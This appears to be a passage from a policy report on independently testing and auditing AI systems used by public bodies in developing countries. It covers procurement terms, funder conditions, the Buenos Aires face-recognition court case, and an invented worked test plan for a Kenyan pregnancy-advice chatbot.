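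Rodrigo Moya, who managed the projects, complained that the template gave more weight to price than to a supplier's experience with bias or data protection. But he also told Kaye that it made suppliers do the analysis and gave him a reason to spend time on ethical questions when deadlines were tight. ChileCompra withdrew the template in December 2023 because of a new purchasing law. Its replacement, updated in March 2026, suggests contract clauses on algorithmic audits, but the OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) lists it as non-binding.

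In September 2025 Chile's transparency council, the Consejo para la Transparencia, posed as an ordinary citizen and asked 18 agencies for information about their automated systems. Its *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) says that ten agencies reported 14 systems. They supplied progress, result or audit reports for five systems, said they had none for seven, and did not answer for two. The pensions agency had reports for only one of its three systems, a model that predicts who will fail to collect a state pension. It was also the only one of the three covered by an agreement with GobLab. This suggests that an outside partner can make documented testing more likely, although a single agency is weak evidence.

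The figure of seven systems without reports may be too high. Consejo para la Transparencia lists SUSESO as having no report, but SUSESO mentioned a final report on its sick-leave model without attaching it. SUSESO also refused to release the manual for its maternity benefit system, arguing that disclosure would interfere with its inspections. A purchasing rule can therefore lead to a test that is not made public.

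GobLab advised on the sick-leave model and its tools then scored the result, so it could not have certified that model under the rules for product certifiers. Its help made the model easier to examine, but a different university should do the final test.

A ministry elsewhere can copy the useful part of the template without waiting for a national rule. It could withhold 20 percent of the price until the system passes a test described in the tender, and reserve the right to cancel after a second failure. The ministry has to set these terms before signing the contract, because a supplier has little reason to accept new tests afterwards. If a foundation donates a chatbot, the ministry has no payment to withhold, and the foundation has most of the bargaining power.

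### Evaluation as a condition of funding

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require independent evaluations. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development is $350–600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Under their proposal, every grant or loan would pay for an evaluation from the project budget, and systems with more power over people would get more scrutiny. Evaluators would measure effects on people and involve local experts and communities. Funders would add these checks to their existing reviews, secure publication rights before anyone knows the findings, and pay for test materials that work with any supplier's model.

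The $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation is a good test case. It combines grants, credits for using Anthropic's models and technical support, for health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the ambition but worry that the supplier's own benchmarks will decide whether the services work. The size of the partnership does not settle this. A country offered one of the projects should read the terms of the individual agreement:

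| Question | Terms that meet the proposal | Terms that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | A local body with no stake in the model | Anthropic or the organisation that runs the project |
| What do they measure? | What happened to patients, pupils or farmers | A score on the supplier's benchmark |
| Who decides on publication? | The evaluator, by a date in the agreement | The funder, after seeing the result |
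| What follows a failure? | Payment stops, or pays for repairs | The project team considers the findings |
| What remains when the subsidy ends? | Test questions that the country can use on any model | Nothing that works without Anthropic's model |

The evaluation budget has to be in cash rather than model credits because it pays the wages of people, such as midwives, who check answers. If half of the $200 million were cash, 2 percent of that cash would pay for 40 evaluations, assuming each costs $50,000.

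If foreign funders require tests, a foundation in Seattle could end up deciding what counts as harm in Kisumu, just as the lead institutes set the scoring rules in the joint testing exercises. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want that decision to stay local. To allow this, a funder could require a test but let a local university and the people who use the service choose the harms and pass marks. Governments can also negotiate directly with AI companies. According to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026), Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic in September 2026 that creates a framework for cooperation on responsible AI. Kenya could use that relationship to ask for independent testing.

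Evaluation can also delay a service that people need. Running the test during a limited launch, as Penda Health did with its clinical assistant, can avoid much of the delay. That approach suits a tool whose errors a clinician can catch, but it is much harder to defend for a childhood alert system, where a false alert can send state officials to a family's home.

Dependence on the funder is harder to fix. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and a funder wants to show that its money did some good. Eticas is in this position, because every evaluation it describes happened at a funder's discretion. Several funders could pay into a common pool and let a separate panel assign the evaluators and pay them in full whatever the result. The pool would still depend on the funders' goodwill, so the right to publish matters even more.

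### What publication changes

Two of Eticas's audits allow a rough comparison. The firm used the same software to look for bias in Robot Laura, the hospital alert system, and in the childhood alert system. The Inter-American Development Bank published the Robot Laura audit in 2021. The institutions that commissioned the childhood audit received it in March 2020 and never released it, even though a funder had prompted the work and given the auditors broad access to data.

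Any hospital can now read Robot Laura's error rates. Outsiders can also check the auditors' work and see, for instance, that the warning about younger women rests on a single missed death. In the other country, a family whose child the system flagged could not use the audit to challenge the decision, and a caseworker could not learn from it how many children the system missed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations, and assume the system is still running.

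They write that the suppressed audit informed no one, but the ministry received it and may have acted on it. They also say the published audit informed the company and a regional policy programme, but they report no later test showing that Robot Laura's alerts improved. Publication lets other people ask for a repair and check whether it was made, but it does not force anyone to make one. As Orembo argues, disclosure has consequences only where other institutions are strong enough to respond.

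There is some evidence from medicine that publication rules change what researchers report. In 2005 medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also cite a study of large publicly funded heart trials, in which 57 percent had positive results before registration became mandatory and 8 percent did afterward. Researchers who have to name their main measure beforehand cannot switch to a more flattering one later. But registration may not explain the whole drop, because treatments and trial methods changed over the same period.

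An AI contract can include this rule too. The evaluator would publish the test plan and pass marks before the test, and the report within, say, 90 days of finishing the test. The operator would get 30 days to correct factual errors and repair security weaknesses, but could not veto publication. The evaluator would leave out personal data and working attacks, and say that it had done so.

### Sector regulators and sandboxes

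A regulator that licenses products can block a product's sale until it passes a test. India already does this for telecom equipment, and its telecom regulator's draft rules would extend the idea to some of the AI that operators use.

Health regulators can have similar power where the law treats software as a medical device. How useful that power is depends on whether they ask for local evidence or accept approval from abroad. In the study by Duggal and colleagues in Chandigarh, a retinal screening product with American approval dropped out after early results showed that it wrongly flagged too many healthy eyes. A regulator that relied on the American approval alone would have let the product through. Regulators could instead grant a provisional licence for a few clinics and require error rates from local patients before a wider launch. If several neighbouring countries want to buy the same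 product, their regulators could share one study and add a small check in each country.

Kenya's Communications Authority supervises trials of AI applications in its regulatory sandbox. Orembo calls this an encouraging first step but warns that the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported systems itself. In principle, a sandbox can give a regulator all three parts of a mandate, because the regulator can require a test before admitting a system, watch the trial and end it.

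How much a sandbox achieves depends on its rules. A company that expects to fail may never apply, and one that leaves after a bad trial may be free to sell the same product outside. Taking part in a sandbox is therefore not evidence that a product works, and a buyer in Nairobi should ask which version took part, which tests it passed, and whether the regulator will release the results.

### A mandate that measures the wrong thing

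Even a legal duty to test can achieve little if the law specifies a poor measure. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of hiring algorithms. Every year, an auditor calculates *impact ratios*, which compare the share of applicants the software selects from each group with the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered had published an audit, and that those that did reported acceptable results.

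An acceptable overall ratio can hide serious discrimination in one kind of job. Suppose software screens applicants for two:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Technical work | 5 of 100 (5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.17 |
| Both together | 85 of 300 (28%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 0.85 |

The combined figure is above 0.8, a minimum that auditors often use, yet a woman who applies for technical work has one-sixth of a man's chance. An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. A hospital alert could flag equal shares of men and women and still miss most of the women who get worse.

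A ministry that copies the New York rule for hospitals or welfare offices would therefore get annual reports that leave out the errors that hurt people, such as missed patients or wrongful refusals. It should require reports of those errors, broken down by group and by the point at which someone makes a decision. It should also require a new test whenever the system changes, since a supplier may update its model between annual tests.

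Officials can also misuse a good result. Moya was concerned that a low bias score would strengthen the case at SUSESO for letting the model decide claims alone. A bias test on a model that advises staff does not show that the model can safely decide without them. A rule that requires a test should state which decisions the result can justify.

### Face recognition in the Buenos Aires courts

In 2019 police in Buenos Aires arrested Guillermo Ibarrola as he left a train station and accused him of a robbery hundreds of miles away in a place he had never visited. Campaigners cite his arrest as an example of the dangers of face recognition, according to The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024). The city had begun using software that year to compare faces on its street cameras with a national list of fugitives. By law, the city could search only for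 people on that list or named in a court order.

ODIA, a digital rights group, sued in 2020, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. The judge ordered an inspection of the monitoring centre, then asked for the fugitive list and the names of everyone whose biometric data the national identity registry had passed to the city. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023) reports that the city had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people. The fugitive list held no more than 40,000 names, according to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026). A technical examination found that 15,459 people who were not on the list had been loaded into the search system.

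This finding did not require access to the algorithm. An accuracy test would have missed the problem, because even software that recognises every face perfectly can be used for an illegal search. The court's power to demand records from two public bodies, which the university lacked in Salta and Amnesty lacked in Telangana, mattered more than technical skill.

The judge ordered the city to suspend the system. In July 2022 the city's highest court removed the judge from the case at the city government's request, as La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported. A second judge ruled in September that the city had put the system into use unconstitutionally, and an appeal court agreed in April 2023. For the city to restart the system, the appeal court required working oversight bodies, an investigation into whether the software affected some groups differently, and public information about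 how it operates.

These conditions amount to a requirement to validate the system, and under the court's ruling the operator cannot use it until that is done. In February 2024 the system was still off because the parties had not agreed on how to audit it, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. It remained off when Amnesty International published its report in August 2026. The childhood alert system, by contrast, continued its monthly scoring without a public audit. Any mandate should therefore state whether a system stays on or off until it is tested.

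Courts are slow and rule only on the case before them. More than three years passed between the system's launch and the judgment that its use was unconstitutional, and the lawsuit needed organisations with lawyers and patience. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) found similar systems spreading in several Argentine provinces. The city has kept expanding its network of cameras and drones, and will not say where the cameras are.

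### After a failed test

Suppose a test finds that the telephone helpline for pregnant women often tells callers to rest when they describe heavy bleeding in Luo. The ministry could respond in several ways, and its contract with the supplier should give it the power to order each one.

The ministry can require a *repair* and a new test. The supplier should not see the new questions beforehand, or it could fix only the answers that failed. Until the repair works, the ministry can impose a *restriction*, such as sending every Luo call to a midwife. The restriction has to be practical, so somebody must check that the midwives can handle the calls.

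*Withdrawal* means switching the helpline off. This is right if callers are in danger and no restriction would protect them, but the ministry must also consider what they would lose. If the nearest clinic is three hours away, the ministry should open a staffed line before closing the automatic one. This is difficult to decide during a crisis, so the ministry and supplier should agree beforehand which test results require a shutdown and who can order it at night.

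*Redress* is for people whom the system has already harmed. The ministry would search the call records for similar questions, phone those women back and arrange care. A welfare agency would reopen wrongful refusals and pay what it owes without waiting for families to complain, since many will not know that software was involved. A court order that keeps face recognition switched off protects future passengers at the station, but does not by itself compensate Ibarrola. Redress also depends on records that link each output to a person, and the operator has to protect those records and eventually delete them.

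The last step is to record the incident so that other operators can learn from it. India's telecom standard for AI incidents, TEC 57090:2025, gives operators a shared format, so a regulator can search hundreds of reports for the same fault. A short entry for the helpline, based on the same idea, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technology | Speech recognition and answer selection, version 3.2 |
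| Place and date | Kisumu County, 20 November 2026 |
| Effect | A caller with heavy bleeding heard advice to rest and reached hospital six hours late |
| Cause | The software misheard a Luo word, and nobody had tested it in Luo |
| Response | All Luo calls go to a midwife; staff are phoning earlier callers |

The entry should leave out the woman's name and village. It should also keep the cause separate from any blame, because a nurse who expects punishment may not report the next case. Operators should also record near misses, such as a wrong answer that a midwife corrected in time.

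The Indian standard doesn't require anyone to report incidents, so an empty database could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported it. A ministry can require reporting in its own contracts, for example within 72 hours of a serious incident. It can then compare the supplier's reports with hospital records and complaints from callers. If hospitals know of five incidents and the supplier has reported one, the ministry can withhold payment for the failure to report as well as for the incidents themselves.

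## A test plan for one system, from request to certificate

Suppose a Kenyan county health department wants to buy a chatbot that advises pregnant women, and asks a nearby university to test it before the department signs a contract. The chatbot, the county and all the results are invented, but the order of work follows a published method from GIZ, Germany's development agency, and the auditing firm Eticas.

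### The GIZ and Eticas guide

*Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) describes a method tried in 2023 on seven AI projects in six African and Asian countries. The assessors collect a project's documents and ask the team to fill in a *model card*, a short structured description of the model, its data and its intended use. They use these to write specific guesses about whom the system could fail. For an app that estimates coffee yields from farmers' photographs, one guess was that the data would leave out farmers without smartphones.

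The assessors and the team choose the main issues in a scoping call of 30 to 45 minutes. About two weeks later, they discuss 10 to 12 open questions for up to two hours with outside experts and, ideally, people who will use the system. The assessors then write a report of three to five pages, in which each recommendation has a task, a responsible person and a due date. A smaller assessment takes 18 to 20 hours of work in total, according to the guide from GIZ's FAIR Forward programme (2026).

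FAIR Forward also describes a version 2.0 that merges the guide's three parts into one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard drew on version 2.0 for their paper but called it forthcoming. FAIR Forward's July list, *Playbooks, Handbooks & Studies* (2026), still offers the three-part version. A university that starts now would probably have to work from the 2024 text.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard report on thirteen assessments between 2022 and 2026, covering systems such as landslide warnings in Rwanda, detection of cashew disease in Ghana and a chatbot for government services in Kenya. FAIR Forward counts more than 16 uses of the guide. The assessors found risks worth fixing in all thirteen systems. Most were at an early stage, so the fixes were cheap. The coffee team could balance men and women in its data and anonymise farmers' records before publishing them. In Rwanda, the assessors recommended adding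 population and construction data so that the risk maps would stay accurate as people build in new places.

According to FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned* (2026), assessments during development worked much better than assessments of finished systems, because some mistakes are hard to undo. For example, a tool designed around large farms may never suit smallholders. This is the programme's own judgement, and it gives no figures to support it. Neither GIZ nor Eticas reports how many recommendations the teams carried out.

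The teams had little reason beyond goodwill to fix the problems the assessors found. They shared code, data and models, but a team that fixed every problem gained no certificate, no advantage in public tenders, no credit with a regulator and no better access to funding. FAIR Forward now advises development agencies to require early ethics checks in contracts and grants. That would make more teams take part, but it would not reward those that fix the problems. A buyer can reward them by holding back part of the price until the system passes.

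The guide is a good start for the pregnancy chatbot but covers only part of the work. Martín Zamorano and colleagues state that an assessment is not an audit and cannot guarantee that a system will cause no harm. They had tried the method mainly on models trained with labelled examples and had not yet evaluated it for generative AI. None of the thirteen systems gives medical advice. Twenty hours is also too short to review hundreds of answers, so the university has to add a larger set of tests.

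### Scope and intended use

The chatbot answers typed questions on a messaging service. A company in Nairobi built it on an American supplier's model. Before any testing, the county and the university agree on one page:

- **Users:** women who are pregnant or gave birth in the last six weeks, registered at one of the county's 12 clinics.
- **Purpose:** general advice, and when to seek care. The chatbot gives no diagnoses or doses.
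- **Languages:** Kiswahili, English and mixtures of the two.
- **Version:** 1.4, with a dated model, prompt, settings and library of medical guidance.
- **Outside the scope:** other languages, voice messages and photographs.

The page has to describe the women who will actually use the service. If clinics register 16-year-olds, limiting the scope to adults would leave the service untested for those girls. The company also needs to block voice messages, or reply that it cannot answer them, because some women will send them anyway.

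### The agreement

The university, the county and the company sign an agreement before the university sees any results. It covers four subjects.

**Access.** The university gets test accounts, the chatbot's prompt and library, and a promise that version 1.4 will stay unchanged during the test. The company gets the American supplier's permission for hostile test messages, because the supplier's terms of use may forbid them.

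**Data protection.** Most tests use invented women and need no personal data. The pilot does need personal data, so the company lists every organisation that stores the messages, and the university receives them without names or phone numbers.

**Ethics approval.** *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a pregnancy chatbot in India. Two ethics committees approved a prospective trial of it, but the American university's board decided that an analysis of stored messages without identifying details was not human subjects research. A Kenyan committee may decide otherwise, so the university in this plan applies for approval before it collects any messages.

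**Publication.** Martín Zamorano and colleagues suggest discussing publication in the scoping call and considering how it may affect people's openness. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want publication rights in the contract. Putting them in the contract is safer for the university, which can still protect that openness by keeping the interviews confidential and publishing only the test results.

The agreement also protects the scoring from the company's influence. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), Nigerian physicians scored answers without knowing which model had written them. That is good practice, but six people involved in the study worked for HelpMum, which developed two of the models. In the county's test, the midwives do not know which version they are scoring, and nobody with ties to the company analyses the results.

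### Harms ranked by severity

Midwives, clinic staff and a few mothers list what could go wrong. They rank the harms by how badly a woman or baby could suffer, and then by how often the situation arises.

| Rank | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death or lasting injury | The chatbot tells a woman with heavy bleeding to rest |
| 2 | A dangerous delay | It tells a woman whose baby is moving less to wait for her next appointment |
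| 3 | Violence or exposure | A husband reads her question about abuse on a shared phone |
| 4 | A needless journey | She pays for transport to hospital because of mild back pain |
| 5 | A useless answer | The reply is correct but in the wrong language |

MATRI uses similar levels. It sorts messages into those that call for emergency care, those that call for same-day care and those it can answer normally. For urgent messages, it sends a reply that experts wrote in advance.

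The Indian team tested this sorting with 150 patient profiles, each turned into three messages, one each in English, Hindi and Assamese. The chatbot recognised 239 of the 270 messages that needed urgent care (88.5 percent) and raised a false alarm on 24 of the other 180 (13.3 percent). The paper's figures imply that the chatbot missed four of 135 immediate emergencies and 27 of 135 same-day cases. Three of the four missed emergencies were in Assamese and one was in Hindi.

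More caution would reduce the missed cases but increase needless journeys, so the county has to measure both.

### Tests and pass limits

The county's clinicians approve the limits before the university runs any tests. A *danger sign* is a symptom that needs immediate or same-day care. An answer is *dangerous* if following it could delay that care or cause serious harm.

| What the testers count | Sample | Pass limit |
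|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers to messages about danger signs | 600 messages, 300 per language | Below 1% with 95% confidence: at most 1 |
| Wrong answers to routine questions | 300 questions | Below 5% with 95% confidence: at most 8 |
| Needless alarms or refusals | The same 300 questions | Below 10% with 95% confidence: at most 21 |
| Loss of accuracy with everyday spelling and mixed language | 200 pairs of messages | At most 5 percentage points |
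| Changes of advice when a message is repeated | 50 messages, five times each | None set; midwives review every change |
| Hostile instructions that the chatbot obeys | 300 varied attempts | None |
| Private details that reach another account | 50 invented users | None |
| Answers that take over 30 seconds | 1,000 messages at the busiest hour's rate | At most 20 |

Each of the 600 messages describes a different situation, and the Kiswahili messages are not translations of the English ones. The midwives also vary the symptom, the week of pregnancy and the wording to keep the tests as independent as possible.

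Real messages could not replace the messages written for the test, because a random sample of them would mostly test advice about food and sleep. In the Indian study, the chatbot sent an emergency reply to only four of 781 real questions.

The limit of 1 percent is a compromise. In the Indian pilot, newly registered women sent an average of 1.14 messages each in two weeks. If 5,000 Kenyan women wrote as often, and one message in 200 described a danger sign, the county would receive about 28 such messages every two weeks. A failure rate of 1 percent would produce a dangerous answer about every seven weeks.

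A limit of 0.1 percent would be much better, but confirming it would take about 3,000 tests with no dangerous answers. If two midwives each spend three minutes on every answer, they need 60 hours in total for 600 answers and 300 hours for 3,000. The county accepts a limit of 1 percent, provided midwives keep checking messages after the launch.

Midwives score all 1,550 answers in the first five rows, which takes 155 hours and costs €1,550 at an assumed €10 an hour. This would add little to the price of a chatbot, which FAIR Forward puts at roughly €30,000 for a simple government one and €120,000 for a complex multilingual one, before advisory services. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, describes a review of similar size, in which physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics.

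An automated judge would be cheaper, but the one in the Indian study at first agreed with experts only 68.3 percent of the time. It marked down honest answers of "I don't know" and treated correct Indian guidelines as errors. Jha and colleagues improved it by giving it the passages each answer was based on. The county could use such a judge for weekly checks on routine questions, after comparing its ratings with those of midwives in Kiswahili.

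### A supervised pilot

In a two-week pilot, 1,000 women at two clinics use the chatbot, and a midwife reads each draft answer and corrects it if necessary before it is sent. This check allows the pilot to run before the university decides whether the chatbot has passed. At night, women get a fixed message with the number of a staffed emergency line.

At the Indian rate of use, the women would send about 1,140 messages, or 81 a day. A midwife would need about four hours a day to read them.

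The pilot can reveal wording that the test writers did not think of, questions that the library does not cover, and clinics that do not answer their phones. Staff call every woman who reports a danger sign to find out whether she reached care. But the pilot might receive only about six messages that describe danger signs. Even if the chatbot drafted a good answer to all six, its true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 39 percent, so the pilot cannot make up for a failure in the larger test.

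Heavy use is also weak evidence of success. In a randomised comparison of about 30,000 women, those with access to MATRI sent 1.57 times as many messages as those with an older question-answering system. Jha and colleagues note that this does not establish better knowledge or health.

### The decision

The chatbot passes every test except the most important one, on messages about danger signs. It gives dangerous answers to two of the 600 messages, both in Kiswahili. It tells a woman with a severe headache and blurred vision, which can be signs of dangerously high blood pressure, to drink water and lie down. It tells another, whose waters have broken ten weeks early, to wait for contractions.

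The observed rate is 2 ÷ 600, or 0.33 percent, which is well below the limit. But the county asked for 95 percent confidence that the *true* rate is below 1 percent. If the true rate *p* were exactly 1 percent, the chance of two or fewer dangerous answers would be

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰ + 600*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁹⁹ + 179,700*p*²(1 − *p*)⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 6.1%

That is more than 5 percent, so the result does not rule out a true rate of 1 percent, and the chatbot fails. The chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.05 percent, which is the one-sided 95 percent upper limit. With one dangerous answer, the upper limit would have been 0.79 percent, and the chatbot would have passed.

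The company may point out that 30 more tests without a failure would bring the upper limit just below 1 percent. The university has to refuse to run them, because the test plan fixed the sample at 600. The county has three choices.

**Repair and retest.** The company could add replies written by midwives for each danger sign, as in MATRI. The replies need to be in Kiswahili from the start, because MATRI's were at first only in English, which worsened its scores for matching the user's language in tests on stored questions. The midwives then write 600 new messages that the company has not seen.

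Retests also need a limit, because a chatbot with a true rate of 1 percent would pass a single test of this kind 1.7 percent of the time, but would pass at least one of three tests 5 percent of the time. The agreement therefore allows only two retests. Even a good chatbot, with a true rate of 0.1 percent, would fail a test about 12 percent of the time.

The county could narrow its chatbot's use to simple questions and pass serious ones to trained staff, as PROMPTS, a text-message service in Kenya, does. PROMPTS answers simple questions automatically and connects a woman to a trained agent if it detects something serious, according to IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research. The Rockefeller Foundation reports that three million Kenyan women have used it. But this approach depends on recognising serious messages, and the county's chatbot failed because it missed two.

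A safer rule would send every message about a symptom to a midwife, and the university would test whether the software follows that rule. In the Indian pilot, about a third of messages mentioned a specific symptom or condition. A group of 5,000 newly registered women would send about 130 such messages a day. At three minutes each, they would take up most of one midwife's working day.

If the county wanted to launch only in English, it would need to run a new English test. The chatbot gave no dangerous answers in 300 English tests, which taken alone would just meet the limit. But if the true rate of dangerous answers were 1 percent in both languages, the chance of a perfect score in at least one of them would be about 10 percent, so choosing the better language after seeing the results doubles the risk of a false pass. An English-only launch would also exclude women who write only in Kiswahili.

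The county should reject the chatbot if it fails both retests, if the company will not identify the model version, or if no midwife is available to take urgent messages. It would then have to spend the money on another way to reach women between clinic visits, such as a staffed phone line.

Repairing the system is the best first choice because the two failures have a clear and fairly cheap remedy. Meanwhile, midwives can keep approving answers at the two pilot clinics.

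### The report and the signed statement

The company produces version 1.5, which gives one dangerous answer in the retest, again in Kiswahili, and passes all the other tests. The university's report puts the results and the remaining risks first. For each outstanding repair, it lists the task, the person responsible and the date, as the GIZ and Eticas guide recommends. An annex contains the limits, the full counts for both versions and sample messages, but not the whole set of messages, because the university may need similar ones again.

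The university has no accredited certification office, so it signs a dated statement instead of a certificate:

> On 16 November 2026 we tested version 1.5 of the county's pregnancy-advice chatbot with 600 new messages about danger signs, half in Kiswahili and half in English. Midwives judged one answer dangerous. The chatbot met the requirement set before the test, which was 95 percent confidence that the rate of dangerous answers was below 1 percent for both languages together. Version 1.4 failed this requirement in September, with two dangerous answers in 600. The county paid for both tests. This statement does not cover later versions, other languages or voice messages.

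The statement does not mean that the chatbot is safe, that it improves women's health, or that its rate of dangerous answers is below 1 percent in Kiswahili alone. One dangerous answer in 300 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6 percent, and a separate claim for Kiswahili would require about 475 messages with no more than one failure. The county should consider paying for the extra messages, since both versions failed only in Kiswahili.

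The company gets the last part of its payment and a public result it can show other counties. Teams in the thirteen assessments got neither for their repairs.

### Events that trigger a new test

The agreement lists the events after which the statement no longer applies, or applies only in part:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, prompt or setting | Repeat all the tests |
| A change to the replies about danger signs | Repeat the 600-message test with new messages |
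| New national medical guidance | Update the library and test the affected topics |
| Voice messages, another language or a new group of users | Write a new scope and validate the chatbot for it |
| A dangerous answer in real use | Midwives take over similar messages the same day, and the company looks for the cause |
| Twelve months without any of these | Repeat the 600-message test and review the harm list |

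MATRI's controlled tests of answer quality used GPT-4-Turbo, but its live service started with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The overall design stayed the same, and the team monitored the live service every week for safety and technical failures. Even so, the county would need new tests before it switched models.

A single dangerous answer in real use does not prove the statement wrong, because a rate below 1 percent still allows some. Three in a month would be evidence against it. With about 60 messages a month about danger signs, a chatbot with a true rate of 1 percent would give three or more dangerous answers in only about 2 percent of months. If that happens, the county should send all messages about symptoms to midwives until the chatbot passes a new test.
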